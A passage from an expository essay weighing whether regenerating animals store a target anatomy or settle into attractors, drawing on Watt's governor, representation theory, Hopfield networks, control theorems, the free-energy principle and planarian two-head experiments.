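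Both codes produce the same 27-segment shape, so nobody could tell from the shape alone which code produced it. A later edit to the string has a more local effect because fewer rounds remain to multiply it. With the original rule, adding one branch after the first round gives 36 segments in the end, and adding it after the second gives 30.

Lobo and colleagues use some terms loosely. Compressing pixels to "5W4B" is not linear in the mathematical sense, and they are wrong that all linear functions are invertible. Adding two numbers is linear, but a total of 5 could come from 2 and 3 or from 1 and 4. Their example does show a difference in locality, meaning whether a small change to the code causes a small change in the matching part of the body.

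This difference helps settle whether an animal's genome counts as a stored target. The genome persists when the animal loses a limb, cells read it constantly, and changing it can change the body. If a stored target required only a store with content and a reader, every animal would have one and there would be nothing to dispute. Lobo and colleagues class gene networks as nonlinear encodings, which hold rules for building rather than a specification of the result. They propose that in some animals these rules first produce a linear record of the body, which regeneration then relies on. They base this mainly on animals whose regrown anatomy changes in one particular place after an injury, a change they think a nonlinear code could hardly explain.

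Such a record would have to avoid Driesch's objection to a plan divided so that each region holds only its own part. Lobo and colleagues accordingly suggest that in planarians the record is smaller than the body, with copies throughout the body. They also expect that repair processes could "read" the record and that other processes could have "written" it, which makes their proposal much more specific than a general memory of shape.

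### When a state represents something

Whether a physical state specifies an anatomy or merely helps to cause it is one case of an older philosophical question about when one thing represents another. Much of the recent argument concerns the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the late eighteenth century. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

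In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that Watt's governor keeps an engine steady without representing anything, and that minds may work in the same way. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) gives the view as the slogan "cognitive agents are dynamical systems". For contrast, he had imagined a computerized governor that would repeatedly measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate the right adjustment and move the valve. Unlike Watt's governor, this device has a separate stored target and comparator.

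Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed. The valve cannot use speed directly, so Watt added the arms to convert speed into a form the valve could use. Van Gelder had objected that the arms always lag a little behind the engine. Bechtel answered that a representation can be late or wrong, as a false alarm is. Van Gelder's main objection was that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too intricate to count as representation. Bechtel saw no reason why a state could not stand in for something it also helped to control.

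Bechtel seems to have the better of this exchange, but winning it would not show that the governor stores a target. On Bechtel's account, the arms represent the engine's present speed. No part of the governor represents the desired speed, and strictly speaking there is no single desired speed. At a steady speed, the arms settle at an angle φ given by

cos φ = *g*/(*l*ω²)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. Arms half a metre long hang at about 38 degrees when the spindle turns 48 times a minute, and at about 66 degrees when it turns 67 times a minute. An engine with a heavier load needs more steam, so the arms must hang lower to keep the valve open wider, and they hang lower only if the engine runs more slowly. Each load therefore has its own resting speed, which also depends on the arms, the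 gears, the linkage and the steam pressure.

The same distinction applies to tissue. Cells that detect how much of the body is present, or which way a wound faces, would be like the governor's arms. *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks* (Bechtel, 2011) extends the argument to the molecular clocks inside single cells, which keep roughly 24-hour time and help other processes run at the right hour. On this view, representation depends on a controller using a state to regulate something else, so it requires neither a brain nor a particular evolutionary history. By that standard, representation of the present anatomy may be common in regenerating animals. A stored target would require an additional state that corresponds to an anatomy the animal does not yet have.

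Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, agreed that the governor has no representations but denied that it is a good model of the mind. Van Gelder had allowed that representations might be attractors, and Eliasmith asked why, in that case, the governor should not count as representational too. The objection is just as serious for biology. If every attractor represents the state at its centre, then every stable anatomy is a stored target, the bowl stores the marble's resting place, and the stored-target account adds nothing to the attractor account.

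Eliasmith (2003), in *Moving beyond Metaphors*, notes that Watt's governor is a standard example of classical control theory, which describes a system only by its inputs and outputs. In the 1960s, engineers began to include variables for a system's internal state. An experiment that cuts an animal and records what grows back has the same limit as the older theory, because it records only an input and an output. To find a stored target, researchers must measure or change something inside the tissue between the cut and the result.

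Bechtel's standard may be too generous. William Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that a state counts as a representation only if it does a job that requires one. When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin moves and sets off the cartridge. The pin's movement carries information about the trigger, and the cartridge responds to it, but calling the pin a representation adds nothing to the causal explanation. A driver, by contrast, can use a map because its lines match the arrangement of the roads, and a mismatch explains a wrong turn.

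By Ramsey's standard, a wound signal that switches on head genes is only a trigger, like a firing pin, even if a head reliably follows. The stored numbers in the model by Bessonov and colleagues are better candidates for a target, because they produce the right body only if they match the signals of a whole one, and wrong numbers explain a wrong body. The voltage pattern in a frog's developing face is harder to classify. Its layout matches that of the future face, but each patch might simply trigger the organ that forms there.

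Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, in *Doing without Representing?* (1994), focus on the task instead. They accept that much behaviour needs no representations, but think that some problems are "representation-hungry", including those that involve absent things and those that require the same response to situations with little in common physically. Regeneration seems to involve both kinds of problem. A fragment must rebuild a head that is absent. Pezzulo and Levin also describe kidney tubules that come out the same size whether many small cells join to form the wall or one very large cell bends round on itself, and ask how the tissue represents the goal of making a tube of that size.

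Neither case establishes that a tissue stores a target. A marble's resting place is empty when the marble starts to roll, so a system can reach an absent state without representing it. Fluid pressure or tension in the wall might also set the width of a tubule however many cells surround it. Clark and Toribio's test is good at identifying cases where a stored target is worth looking for, but an attractor may still explain those cases.

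Nicholas Shea's account, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), is more demanding. The system must reliably produce some outcome from a range of starting conditions, and that outcome must have a history, such as natural selection or learning, that helps explain why the system produces it. The system must also have internal states that correlate with relevant facts or share their structure, and its success must depend on that relation. Shea also distinguishes states that describe how things are from states that direct what to bring about, and a stored target would be a directive state.

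Regeneration easily meets the first of these requirements, and natural selection presumably supplies the history. But meeting those two requirements shows only equifinality with an evolutionary background. Shea's account also requires researchers to identify the internal states and show how cells use them. Without that evidence, regrowing a head counts as a function of the planarian, but there is no known representation of what it is building.

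In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, Levin (2022) rejects the search for a boundary between real cognition and behaviour that only looks like it. Levin instead favours whichever way of treating a system gives the most efficient prediction and control. By this test, treating growth as goal-directed is the better approach if it lets researchers restore a limb that they could not restore by adjusting individual molecules. Such a success would justify trying models with stored targets, but it would be only weak evidence that a store exists, because treating the bottom of a bowl as a marble's goal also predicts where the marble will stop. Pezzulo and Levin go further and propose that the memory is physically present in the tissue's electrical networks.

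### A memory that is also an attractor

Those networks show why the two accounts are not strict alternatives. In a Hopfield network, each unit has the value 1 or −1, and each pair of units has a connection. To store a pattern, the designer sets each connection to the product of the two units' values in that pattern. For example, if a network of four units stores the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), units 1 and 2 have the same value, so their connection is 1. The connection between units 3 and 4 is also 1, and the other four connections are −1.

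To update, a unit multiplies each other unit's value by the connection between the two and adds the results. The unit becomes 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if the sum is negative. Suppose a disturbance flips the first unit, giving (−1, 1, −1, −1). Its sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it returns to 1. The sums for the other three units are 1, −1 and −1, so they keep their values, and the network recovers the stored pattern whichever unit updates first.

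The network also has a landscape. Its energy is the negative of a sum over all six pairs of units, where each pair contributes its connection times the two units' values. With one unit flipped, three pairs contribute 1 and three contribute −1, so the energy is 0. In the stored pattern all six contribute 1, so the energy is −6. Updates never raise the energy, so the stored pattern is an attractor in the same sense as the resting states of the two-gene switch. The reversed pattern, (−1, −1, 1, 1), is also an attractor, because the connections depend only on which units agree in the stored pattern. If two units are flipped, the energy is 2, and which attractor the network reaches depends on the order of updates.

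This network has a store, because its six connections stay the same while the units change. The connections have content, since anyone who inspects them can work out the pattern, though not whether it or its reverse was stored. They are also rewritable, because the designer can store (1, −1, 1, −1) instead by changing four of them, without touching the present values of the units.

It is less clear whether the network has a comparator. Let *m* be the sum of each unit's present value times its stored value, so that *m* is 4 for a perfect match and 2 with one unit flipped. The energy is then (4 − *m*²)/2, which measures how far the network is from the stored pattern or its reverse. But no unit calculates *m* or the energy. Each unit responds only to the sum of its own inputs, and the network corrects errors because all the units do this.

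Pezzulo and Levin illustrate their proposal with a Hopfield network and describe the target morphology as one of its attractors. They suggest that a planarian's electrical network may have one attractor for a one-headed worm and another for a two-headed worm, and that a temporary disturbance can move the body between them. Such a disturbance changes which attractor the worm occupies but leaves the connections intact, so the set of available forms stays the same. Changing the connections could create a form that was not previously available.

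In their speculative scheme, genes supply rough constraints, growth settles into a stable form, and the tissue then records that form for later repair, so the embryo does not begin with a complete record. The attractor account could therefore be right about how an embryo first makes a head, and the stored-target account about how an adult replaces one.

Pezzulo and Levin compare a tissue's voltage pattern to short-term memory and its gap-junction connections to long-term memory. But a lasting memory need not involve any change in connections. Surama Biswas, Levin and colleagues showed this in 2021 by simulating published models of gene networks. They treated some genes as stimuli and another as the response, like the food, neutral stimulus and salivation in Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs. In some networks, a stimulus that had produced no response began to produce one after the researchers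 paired it with an effective stimulus. Training did not change the equations or the strengths of the interactions.

A single protein that promotes its own production can do something similar:

*dm/dt* = 2.5*m*²/(1 + *m*²) − *m* + *s*

Here *m* is the amount of the protein and *s* is extra production caused by outside signals. Without signals, *m* has attractors at 0 and 2, with the boundary between their basins at 0.5. Suppose signals A and B each add 0.08 to *s*. Either one alone raises *m* from 0 to only about 0.11, and *m* falls back to 0 when the signal stops. Together they remove the lower attractor. If they last for more than about six units of time, *m* passes 0.5 and keeps rising to 2 even after they stop. Suppose also that the cell always responds to A, but responds to B only when *m* is high. After one long pairing of A and B, the cell will respond to B alone, although the constants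 in the equation have not changed.

Biologists could correctly say either that this cell stored a memory or that it moved to another basin. Finding a memory or an attractor therefore would not refute either account. A more useful question is whether a separable, readable and rewritable state specifies the final anatomy. A state is separable if it can differ between two animals with the same present anatomy. It is readable if cells respond to it and a researcher who knows the code can work out the final anatomy from it without running the whole growth process. It is rewritable if changing it alone makes the body grow toward the anatomy that the new content specifies. Whether cells also compare that content with the present body is a further question.

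A thermostat's dial and the connections of a Hopfield network meet all three conditions, while the shape of a bowl does not, because it is the landscape itself. A genome is separable and rewritable, but at present the only general way to find out what body a new genome will produce is to let it develop. A switch that holds "head" or "tail" also meets the conditions, though it specifies very little. A tissue could store only that choice while its dynamics supply everything else about the head.

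## Must a system that reaches a target contain a model of it?

If every system that reliably reached a target had to contain a model of it, regeneration alone would prove that tissues store one. Several general results seem to suggest that such a model is necessary. In *Knowing one's place*, Friston, Levin and colleagues (2015) simulated cells that each carry a model of the finished body, and presented their approach as consistent with one of these results, the good regulator theorem.

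### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system whose state varies at random, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. They counted a regulator as successful if it made the outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimized their entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

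Suppose the weather alone would leave a room at 0, 5 or 10 degrees, with equal probability, and a heater can add 10, 15 or 20. If the heater's setting is random, the room can be anywhere from 10 to 30 degrees, and the entropy of its temperature is about 2.2 bits. If the heater adds 20 on the coldest days, 15 on the middle ones and 10 on the warmest, the room is always at 20 degrees and the entropy is zero.

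The proof starts by supposing that the best possible heater sometimes produces 20 degrees and sometimes 25 in the same weather. If it instead always produced whichever of the two temperatures was more common overall in that weather, the outcomes would be more predictable, so the original heater could not have been the best possible. The best regulator must therefore produce a single outcome for each state of the system. It might still alternate at random between two actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby call that unnecessarily complex. The simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state with the same action.

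The good regulator theorem proves only that a good regulator "models" the system in the sense that its action is a function of the system's state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a device that merely copied its input would qualify. Harwood (2024) notes in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* that a device that always did the same thing would also qualify. In the comments on Wentworth's post, a reader imagines a regulator that could sometimes clear rubbish from the streets, but never reliably. If it does nothing, the streets are always full of rubbish and, under the theorem, it qualifies as a good regulator.

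For regeneration, a more basic problem is that the proof doesn't involve a target. Conant and Ashby begin with a set of good outcomes but replace it with entropy before they prove anything. A heater that adds 30, 25 and 20 degrees keeps the room at 30, and by their standard it is as good as one that keeps the room at the temperature its owner wants. Harwood repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit. Even on a generous reading, then, the theorem would show that the heater has a model of the weather, not of the desired temperature. The equivalent in an animal would be a model of injuries, or of the body's present state.

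Conant and Ashby also thought little of the kind of regulation that the stored-target account proposes. They describe a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its skin detects the cold and its body produces extra heat before its blood can cool, so the blood warms slightly. A brain centre also responds to falls in blood temperature, but only as a reserve. They considered this second method inferior because it can act only after an error has occurred. A tissue that acts on the difference between its present anatomy and a stored one uses the second method. Conant and Ashby thought the theorem covered both methods, but Wentworth argues that its content is trivial for feedback control.

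### Repairing the theorem

The original proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system. Wentworth's first fix gives it only some data from which to estimate the system's state. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had calculated the probability of each state and acted only on those probabilities. Wentworth was unsure whether this also held when the aim was to minimize entropy, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for that case. However, a regulator can behave this way without containing an estimate of the system's state.

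Wentworth's second repair does require a model. Wentworth proves that a regulator must store exactly the probabilities its early data imply if it makes the best possible decisions, has to keep information for later, stores as little as it can, and may face a sufficiently wide range of tasks. For example, a scout surveying a valley with only a small notebook needs to write just one word if the commander will ask only whether the bridge is standing. If the commander might ask anything, the scout must record everything the survey revealed that could affect a decision.

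An adult animal resembles the scout in that it could later face any of many tasks, depending on the wound. But a fragment still has its genome and its remaining tissue, so it may not need to have stored anything while the body was whole. There is also no reason to assume that regeneration involves the best possible decisions or the smallest possible memory. And Wentworth's regulator stores information about the state of the system. The goal lies in the scoring rule that defines a good decision, and that rule need not be in the regulator's memory.

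The most general repair applies to every good regulator, but it makes the model partly the work of an observer. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, consider an agent coupled to an environment. An observer chooses which joint states of the two count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a group of good joint states that the pair will never leave once inside. The observer can then say that the agent, in any internal state, "believes" the environment is in one of the states that accompany that internal state within the group. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change in a way that is consistent with knowing the environment's rules.

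A simple heater is either on or off. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The heater then switches on if the room is at 19 degrees or below, and off if it is at 20 or above. If the heater is on at 19, the room warms to 20 and the heater goes off. The room then cools to 19 and the heater comes on again. An observer who considers only these two combinations of temperature and heater setting can say that the heater believes the room is at 19 when it is on and at 20 when it is off. Another observer may accept anything from 18 to 21 degrees and consider the largest set of combinations from which the room never leaves this range. That observer can say that the same heater believes the room is at 18, 19 or 20 when it is on, and at 19, 20 or 21 when it is off.

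Virgo and colleagues accept that their theorem assigns a model even to a doorstop. They call this model trivial because a doorstop has only one internal state, so its "beliefs" never change. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one is at the other extreme, and the beliefs assigned to the detective would reflect real knowledge of the case.

The theorem therefore cannot show that a planarian stores a target. The observer chooses the set of good states, which Virgo and colleagues do not expect to be a physical property of the system. If a biologist chooses the normal anatomy as the good state, the theorem applies whether the worm holds a record of that anatomy or settles into it without one. The definition also does not require a system to recover from a disturbance, so a pencil balanced on its point would qualify as long as nothing touched it.

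### Integral feedback

Control theory has a result that identifies a more definite internal model. Let *y* be a quantity that a system regulates, *u* a control signal and *d* a disturbance from outside:

*dy/dt* = *u* + *d* − *y*

*du/dt* = *k*(*r* − *y*)

The set point *r* is 10. The control signal *u* keeps changing as long as *y* differs from 10, so it adds up past errors, which engineers call integral feedback. With no disturbance, both *y* and *u* rest at 10. Suppose *d* then jumps to 4 and stays there. If *k* is 0.25, *y* climbs to about 12.9 after two units of time and then falls back, while *u* declines. The system comes to rest with *y* at exactly 10 and *u* at 6.

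A controller that responded only to the present error would do worse. If *u* were 10 + 3(10 − *y*), the same disturbance would leave *y* at 11 permanently, because *u* could stay below 10 only while *y* stayed above 10. Watt's governor also leaves a lasting error of this kind.

The control signal in the integral controller fell by 4, the size of the disturbance. Once *y* is back at 10, *u* holds its new value without further input, just as the disturbance holds steady. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* states the general idea, known as the internal model principle. A system that fully cancels every disturbance of a certain type must contain a part that can generate disturbances of that type by itself. For constant disturbances, that part is typically an integrator such as *u*.

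The model is specific to its type of disturbance. If *d* grew steadily by 0.4 per unit of time, *u* would have to keep falling at the same rate, which it can do only while *y* is too high. With *k* at 0.25, *y* would settle at 11.6. Removing that error would take a second integrator.

All this concerns the disturbance, but a stored target would have to correspond to *r*. Sontag points out that the set point's value is a matter of convention, because measuring *y* from its set point turns any such problem into holding a quantity at zero. The proof then starts from a problem that doesn't contain the number 10, so it cannot show that anything in the system stores that number.

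In a cell, *r* may be no more than a ratio of two rates. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* describes how a cell could build an integrator. The regulated quantity drives production of some molecule, while enzymes that are already working at full capacity destroy the molecule at a constant rate. Call its amount *v*, and suppose that it lowers *y*:

*dy/dt* = 15 − *v* + *d* − *y*

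*dv/dt* = 0.25*y* − 2.5

These are the earlier equations with *u* = 15 − *v*. The amount *v* stops changing only when *y* is 2.5/0.25, or 10. When the disturbance increases to 4, *v* rises from 5 to 9 and *y* returns to 10, although no molecule in the cell represents the number 10.

Whether this cell stores a target depends on facts that are not in the equations. Doubling the amount of the destroying enzyme would move the set point to 20. If that amount could change independently while *y* was still at 10, it would be separable and rewritable, and anyone who knew the rates could read the new set point from it. The enzyme would then work like a thermostat's dial, though it would hold only a single number and no anatomy. If the cell's chemistry fixes both rates, their ratio is part of the dynamics, like the slope of a bowl.

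The best-known biological example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims toward food by detecting changes in chemical concentrations around it. When a concentration rises and stays high, the signal to the cell's motors changes briefly and then returns to its previous level. *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) explained this return as integral feedback. Earlier theory and experiments had shown that the return stays precise even when the amounts and reaction rates of the proteins vary greatly, as an integrator would ensure. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* identifies the integrator as the reactions that add methyl groups to the cell's receptors and remove them.

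Sontag works through a mathematical model of this system. The combined concentration of bound and unbound receptors acts as the integrator, because it changes at a rate equal to the difference between the resting and present activity. The resting activity is the sum of two constants in the equations. So the model has an identifiable part that adjusts to the outside concentration, but no separate part that records the resting level.

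The principle also depends on assumptions that living things may not meet. A system whose output is zero whatever happens regulates perfectly and contains no model, so every version of the theorem must exclude such systems. Sontag's version does this by requiring the output to react to sudden changes in the input. The cancellation must also be complete. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell. A controller without an integrator can come close. For example, replacing the 3 in the simple controller above with 39 would leave *y* at 10.1.

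Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine an abstract version of the principle and find two of its four assumptions especially strong. The first is that the controller stops responding to anything outside itself once the system is in a target state. They note that this fails when a controller must keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin of error. It would probably fail in planarians too, because they replace worn-out cells throughout life. The second assumption is that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system, which they find hard to justify in practice. Even when both assumptions hold, the "model" is a mapping that a designer or theorist draws between the controller and the rest of the system, and need not correspond to a separate mechanism inside the controller.

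The internal model principle concerns disturbances that persist, such as a constant push. Most regeneration experiments fall outside it because a cut changes the state of the body only once. The substance that settles at *a*/*k* recovers from a single extra dose without an integrator, though a permanent leak would move its resting level. The principle would become relevant if a worm regrew its exact normal proportions while a drug continuously disturbed its growth signals. Even then, it would imply only that the worm contained something able to match the drug's effect.

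### Attractors described as expectations

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle is broader than either theorem. It describes a system that stays within a limited range of states as if the system expected to be in those states and acted to fulfill that expectation.

A marble in a gently shaking bowl shows how dynamics can turn into expectations. Let *x* be the marble's position, with the bottom of the bowl at 10, and suppose that the marble drifts back at an average speed of *x* − 10. Over a long time, its positions form a bell curve centred on 10, and for the right amount of shaking the curve has a standard deviation of 1. This is a stationary distribution, because the curve stays the same while the marble keeps moving. The "surprisal" of a position is minus the logarithm of its probability density:

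−ln *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 10)²/2 + constant

The slope of this function is *x* − 10, so on average the marble moves down the slope of its surprisal. The density at 13 is about a ninetieth of the density at 10. Someone could therefore say the marble expects or prefers to be near 10, finds 13 very surprising, and moves to avoid surprise.

Describing the marble this way adds no new part to it or to the bowl. The bowl's shape and the shaking produced the distribution of the marble's positions, so explaining its return to 10 by its expectation of being there would be circular. Biologists use much the same function when they estimate a landscape from the states that cells most often occupy.

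The full principle adds a boundary, called a Markov blanket, between a system and its surroundings. A cell's boundary might consist of receptors through which the outside affects the inside, and structures through which the cell acts on the outside. The principle treats the cell's internal state as representing a probability distribution over what lies outside. Free energy is then the surprisal plus a measure of how far that distribution is from the correct one. Friston and colleagues rely on a mathematical result, the free-energy lemma, that internal and active states change in ways that reduce free energy. If so, the cell behaves as though it were inferring what is outside and acting to fulfil its predictions.

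For a real organism, Friston and colleagues explain, the function that describes its preferred states exists but is almost impossible to work out. In their simulation, they therefore chose the preferred states themselves and derived the cells' movements from them. Eight identical cells started at the same point, each carrying the same table. The table listed eight positions in a simple body with a head, a middle and a tail, and the combination of four chemical signals that a cell in each position should release. Each cell used the signals it detected to estimate which position was its own. It then moved and released signals in ways that reduced the difference between the signals it detected and those the table predicted.

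The cells spread out quickly and took on different types at about the eighth of 32 steps. The researchers ended the run before the match was complete, with some cells' identities still ambiguous between neighbouring body regions. In another run, they cut the group in two after eight steps and copied the cells in each half to simulate cell division. Both halves rearranged themselves toward a whole body, though the head half took longer. Because the researchers did the copying, this run could not test how a tissue stops making new cells at the right number.

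This simulation is a stored-target model. The table is separate from the cells' present positions, anyone can read the final form from it, and changing its entries would change that form. The difference between predicted and detected signals serves as a comparator. The simulation also shows why a wrong anatomy is poor evidence of a wrong target. When Friston and colleagues made the cells less sensitive to a signal that head cells release, the head came out too small, although the table had not changed.

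But Friston and colleagues wrote the table themselves rather than deriving it from the free-energy principle, and they acknowledge that it is fairly arbitrary. The later simulation in *Active inference, morphogenesis, and computational psychiatry* also starts with a target that its designers specified for eight cells. *Multiscale integration* describes the model that the cells share in the 2015 simulation as a metaphor for shared genetic information. It is doubtful that cells literally share such a model, because no genome is known to contain a list of positions like this. Much like the model by Bessonov and colleagues, the 2015 simulation shows that cells with a common target could organize themselves.

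### Objections to the principle

Critics have also questioned the mathematics. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, gave counterexamples to the original free-energy lemma and argued that interpreting internal states as beliefs was not sufficiently justified. Friston and two colleagues replied in 2021 that their observations applied to an early formulation, and used them to clarify which connections between a system and its surroundings the argument allows.

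In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues tested the principle's conditions on some of the simplest systems available, with only weak, linear interactions. The conditions held only for a narrow range of systems, which excluded those with the asymmetric interactions typical of living things and their environments. They also objected that a central step assumes the motion of the average state equals the average of the motions, which is not true in general even for these simple systems.

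Defenders of the free energy principle conceded part of this. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) discuss an ambiguity in how earlier papers describe the movement of a system's most likely state, but argue that the critics misinterpreted the relation between surprisal and free energy. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) calls the critics' derivations largely correct and accepts that the usual version of the principle is inappropriate for certain simple systems. Sakthivadivel conjectures that a version based on whole paths through time, instead of single states, would restore the principle's explanatory power.

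A version based on paths might suit embryos better, because an embryo passes through each stage once rather than staying near a stationary distribution. *Information and Self-Organization II* makes the related point that, although the principle may be a general account of homeostasis (the maintenance of steady conditions in the body), development also involves dramatic changes of structure.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature on the free-energy principle often treats a Markov blanket as a real boundary in the world, which the mathematics alone does not justify. Markov blankets began as a statistical tool for deciding which variables in a model researchers can ignore. The same objection applies to expectations, because a scientist can use a probability distribution to describe a tissue without the tissue containing or using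 that distribution.

Virgo and colleagues developed their theorem partly in an attempt to remove the approximations and technical assumptions from one version of the free-energy principle. They do not know whether the theorem and the principle are precisely related. Their result suggests that one part of the principle may still hold without those assumptions, namely that an observer can consistently assign beliefs to any good regulator, though sometimes trivially.

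Even if its defenders answered every technical objection, the free-energy principle would still not distinguish an attractor landscape from a stored target, because it can describe both in the same terms. Tilting a bowl shifts the distribution of a marble's positions in it, and turning a thermostat's dial shifts the distribution of the room's temperatures. Either system can then be described as expecting a different state.

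Particular models based on the free-energy principle can be more informative than the principle itself, because they propose a separate part that holds the target. Friston and colleagues mostly suppose that genes encode the cells' table, but they also suggest that cells might learn some of it during growth. They cite planarians that keep regrowing two heads after a brief change to their gap junctions. If those worms had acquired a new target, some physical difference in their tissue would have to hold it, and the principle does not indicate where to find that difference.

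## Anatomy that can be rewritten

Planarians are useful for studying that difference, because three days in a drug can change what they regrow months later. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, cut the heads and tails off *Dugesia japonica* worms and kept the trunks for three days in octanol, an alcohol that blocks gap junctions. They then moved the trunks to plain water and examined them 21 days after the cut. Of 593 trunks, 25 per cent had a head at each end, 72 per cent looked normal, and the remaining 3 per cent or so had no eyes and no regular shape.

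Octanol leaves a worm's tissues within 24 hours, but its effect lasted. When the researchers cut both heads off 100 two-headed worms and left the middle pieces in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again. They could repeat this over several months, until the worms became too small to cut. Two-headed worms that split on their own, which is how planarians most often reproduce, also produced two-headed worms. Octanol does not alter DNA, and the worms were clones, so a genetic explanation is unlikely.

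Durant and colleagues recut 155 of the normal-looking worms in plain water, some as late as eight weeks after the original cut, and 23 per cent grew two heads, which untreated pieces of that size never do. Of 439 worms recut in octanol, 24.5 per cent grew two heads, so a second dose made no difference to the odds. Levin's laboratory had assumed for years that the drug had failed to affect such worms. The researchers call them "cryptic".

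Suppose that a piece cut from a one-headed worm always has a one in four chance of growing two heads, that two-headed worms never revert, and that an experimenter takes one piece from each worm at every cut. Out of 100 treated trunks, about 25 would be two-headed after the first cut, 44 after the second and 58 after the third. Neighbouring pieces of the same worm can grow differently, so the outcome does not seem to be fixed in the intact animal. Yet Pezzulo, LaPalme and colleagues (2019) point out in *Bistability of Somatic Pattern Memories* that the cells within a piece all build the same body, rather than some making a head while their neighbours make a tail.

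Cryptic worms look the same as untreated worms but regrow differently, so something in their tissue must differ. This makes them better evidence than two-headed worms for a stored state separable from the worm's present anatomy, because the anatomy of two-headed worms is already unusual.

### A head-like voltage in the tail

Durant and colleagues ran several tests to find the difference. They stained cryptic worms for three genes active in mature head tissue and found no hidden head in the tail, nor any activity there from *ndk*, a gene that switches on early in head formation. A gene typical of tails was as active as in untreated worms, and dividing neoblasts had their usual distribution. Some of these tests used only five or ten worms, and the researchers accept that a gene they did not test could still be responsible.

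They then soaked worms in a dye that glows more brightly where the inside of cells is less negative. In untreated worms, the head end was less negative than the tail. Cryptic worms had a second less negative region near the tail, so both ends had a voltage typical of a head. The difference between their tails and those of untreated worms was statistically significant (p = 0.025).

This is the most direct evidence that voltage holds the missing information, but it has two weaknesses. Planarians are opaque, so the dye shows voltage in at most the outer 50 micrometres or so, and the voltage of deeper tissue is unknown. The measurements also focused on cryptic worms that later grew two heads. Without the same measurements for those that grew one, it is hard to tell whether the voltage indicates a coming second head or only the instability shared by all cryptic worms. Since two pieces of the same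 worm can grow different numbers of heads, the voltage of the whole worm could at best indicate the probability of each outcome.

The team tried to reverse the change with SCH-28080, a drug that blocks an ion pump and makes planarian cells more negative. They cut both heads off 102 two-headed worms and soaked the middle pieces in it. Of these, 34 per cent grew into normal single-headed worms, and they and their descendants stayed single-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 controls, which received only the solvent, remained two-headed. The drug had a larger effect on cryptic worms. Of 100 treated, 1 per cent grew two heads, compared with 23 per cent in plain water. The resulting single-headed worms were normal, not cryptic.

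These results show that a brief treatment can switch the body's layout in either direction, but not that the drug rewrote a description of the body. According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, SCH-28080 makes ordinary pieces of the same species regrow without a head. In a two-headed worm, it may simply suppress a head at one wound long enough for a tail to form there. The worm would then have the usual head-to-tail pattern, which maintains itself, and the drug would only have pushed the worm from one basin into another.

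The same review lists other treatments that produce two heads in this species. One is ivermectin, which opens channels for chloride ions. Others disturb signalling by serotonin, dopamine or acetylcholine, chemicals best known for carrying messages between nerve cells. When such different treatments lead to the same body, the likeliest explanation is that the two-headed form was already a possible outcome of the worm's dynamics, not that each drug created the same new plan.

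### Why two heads might persist

The two-headed form may also persist for a fairly simple reason. The activity of the gene *notum* at wounds suggests that tissue beside a cut already differs according to the direction it faces. The two-headed worms that Durant and colleagues recut had two pharynges (feeding tubes), which suggests that each half of the trunk was organized around its own head. If so, cutting off both heads leaves two wounds that each face a missing head, and normal regeneration would produce a head at both.

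Under this explanation, the trunk would not need to contain a record of a two-headed body. The explanation might also account for an awkward result from earlier octanol work, mentioned by Lobo and colleagues, in which certain fragments of two-headed worms regrow as normal worms, since a fragment from one side of the middle would have all its tissue facing the same way. But it does not work for cryptic worms, whose tails seemed normal by every test except voltage.

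Durant and colleagues propose a model in which a signal normally travels through gap junctions from the front of the worm to the rear and ensures that each wound grows the right structure. Octanol interrupts this signal, and the processes that build heads and tails then compete at the rear wound. If a tail wins, the new tail still has a head-like voltage, which prevents the signal from restarting, so heads and tails compete again at the next cut.

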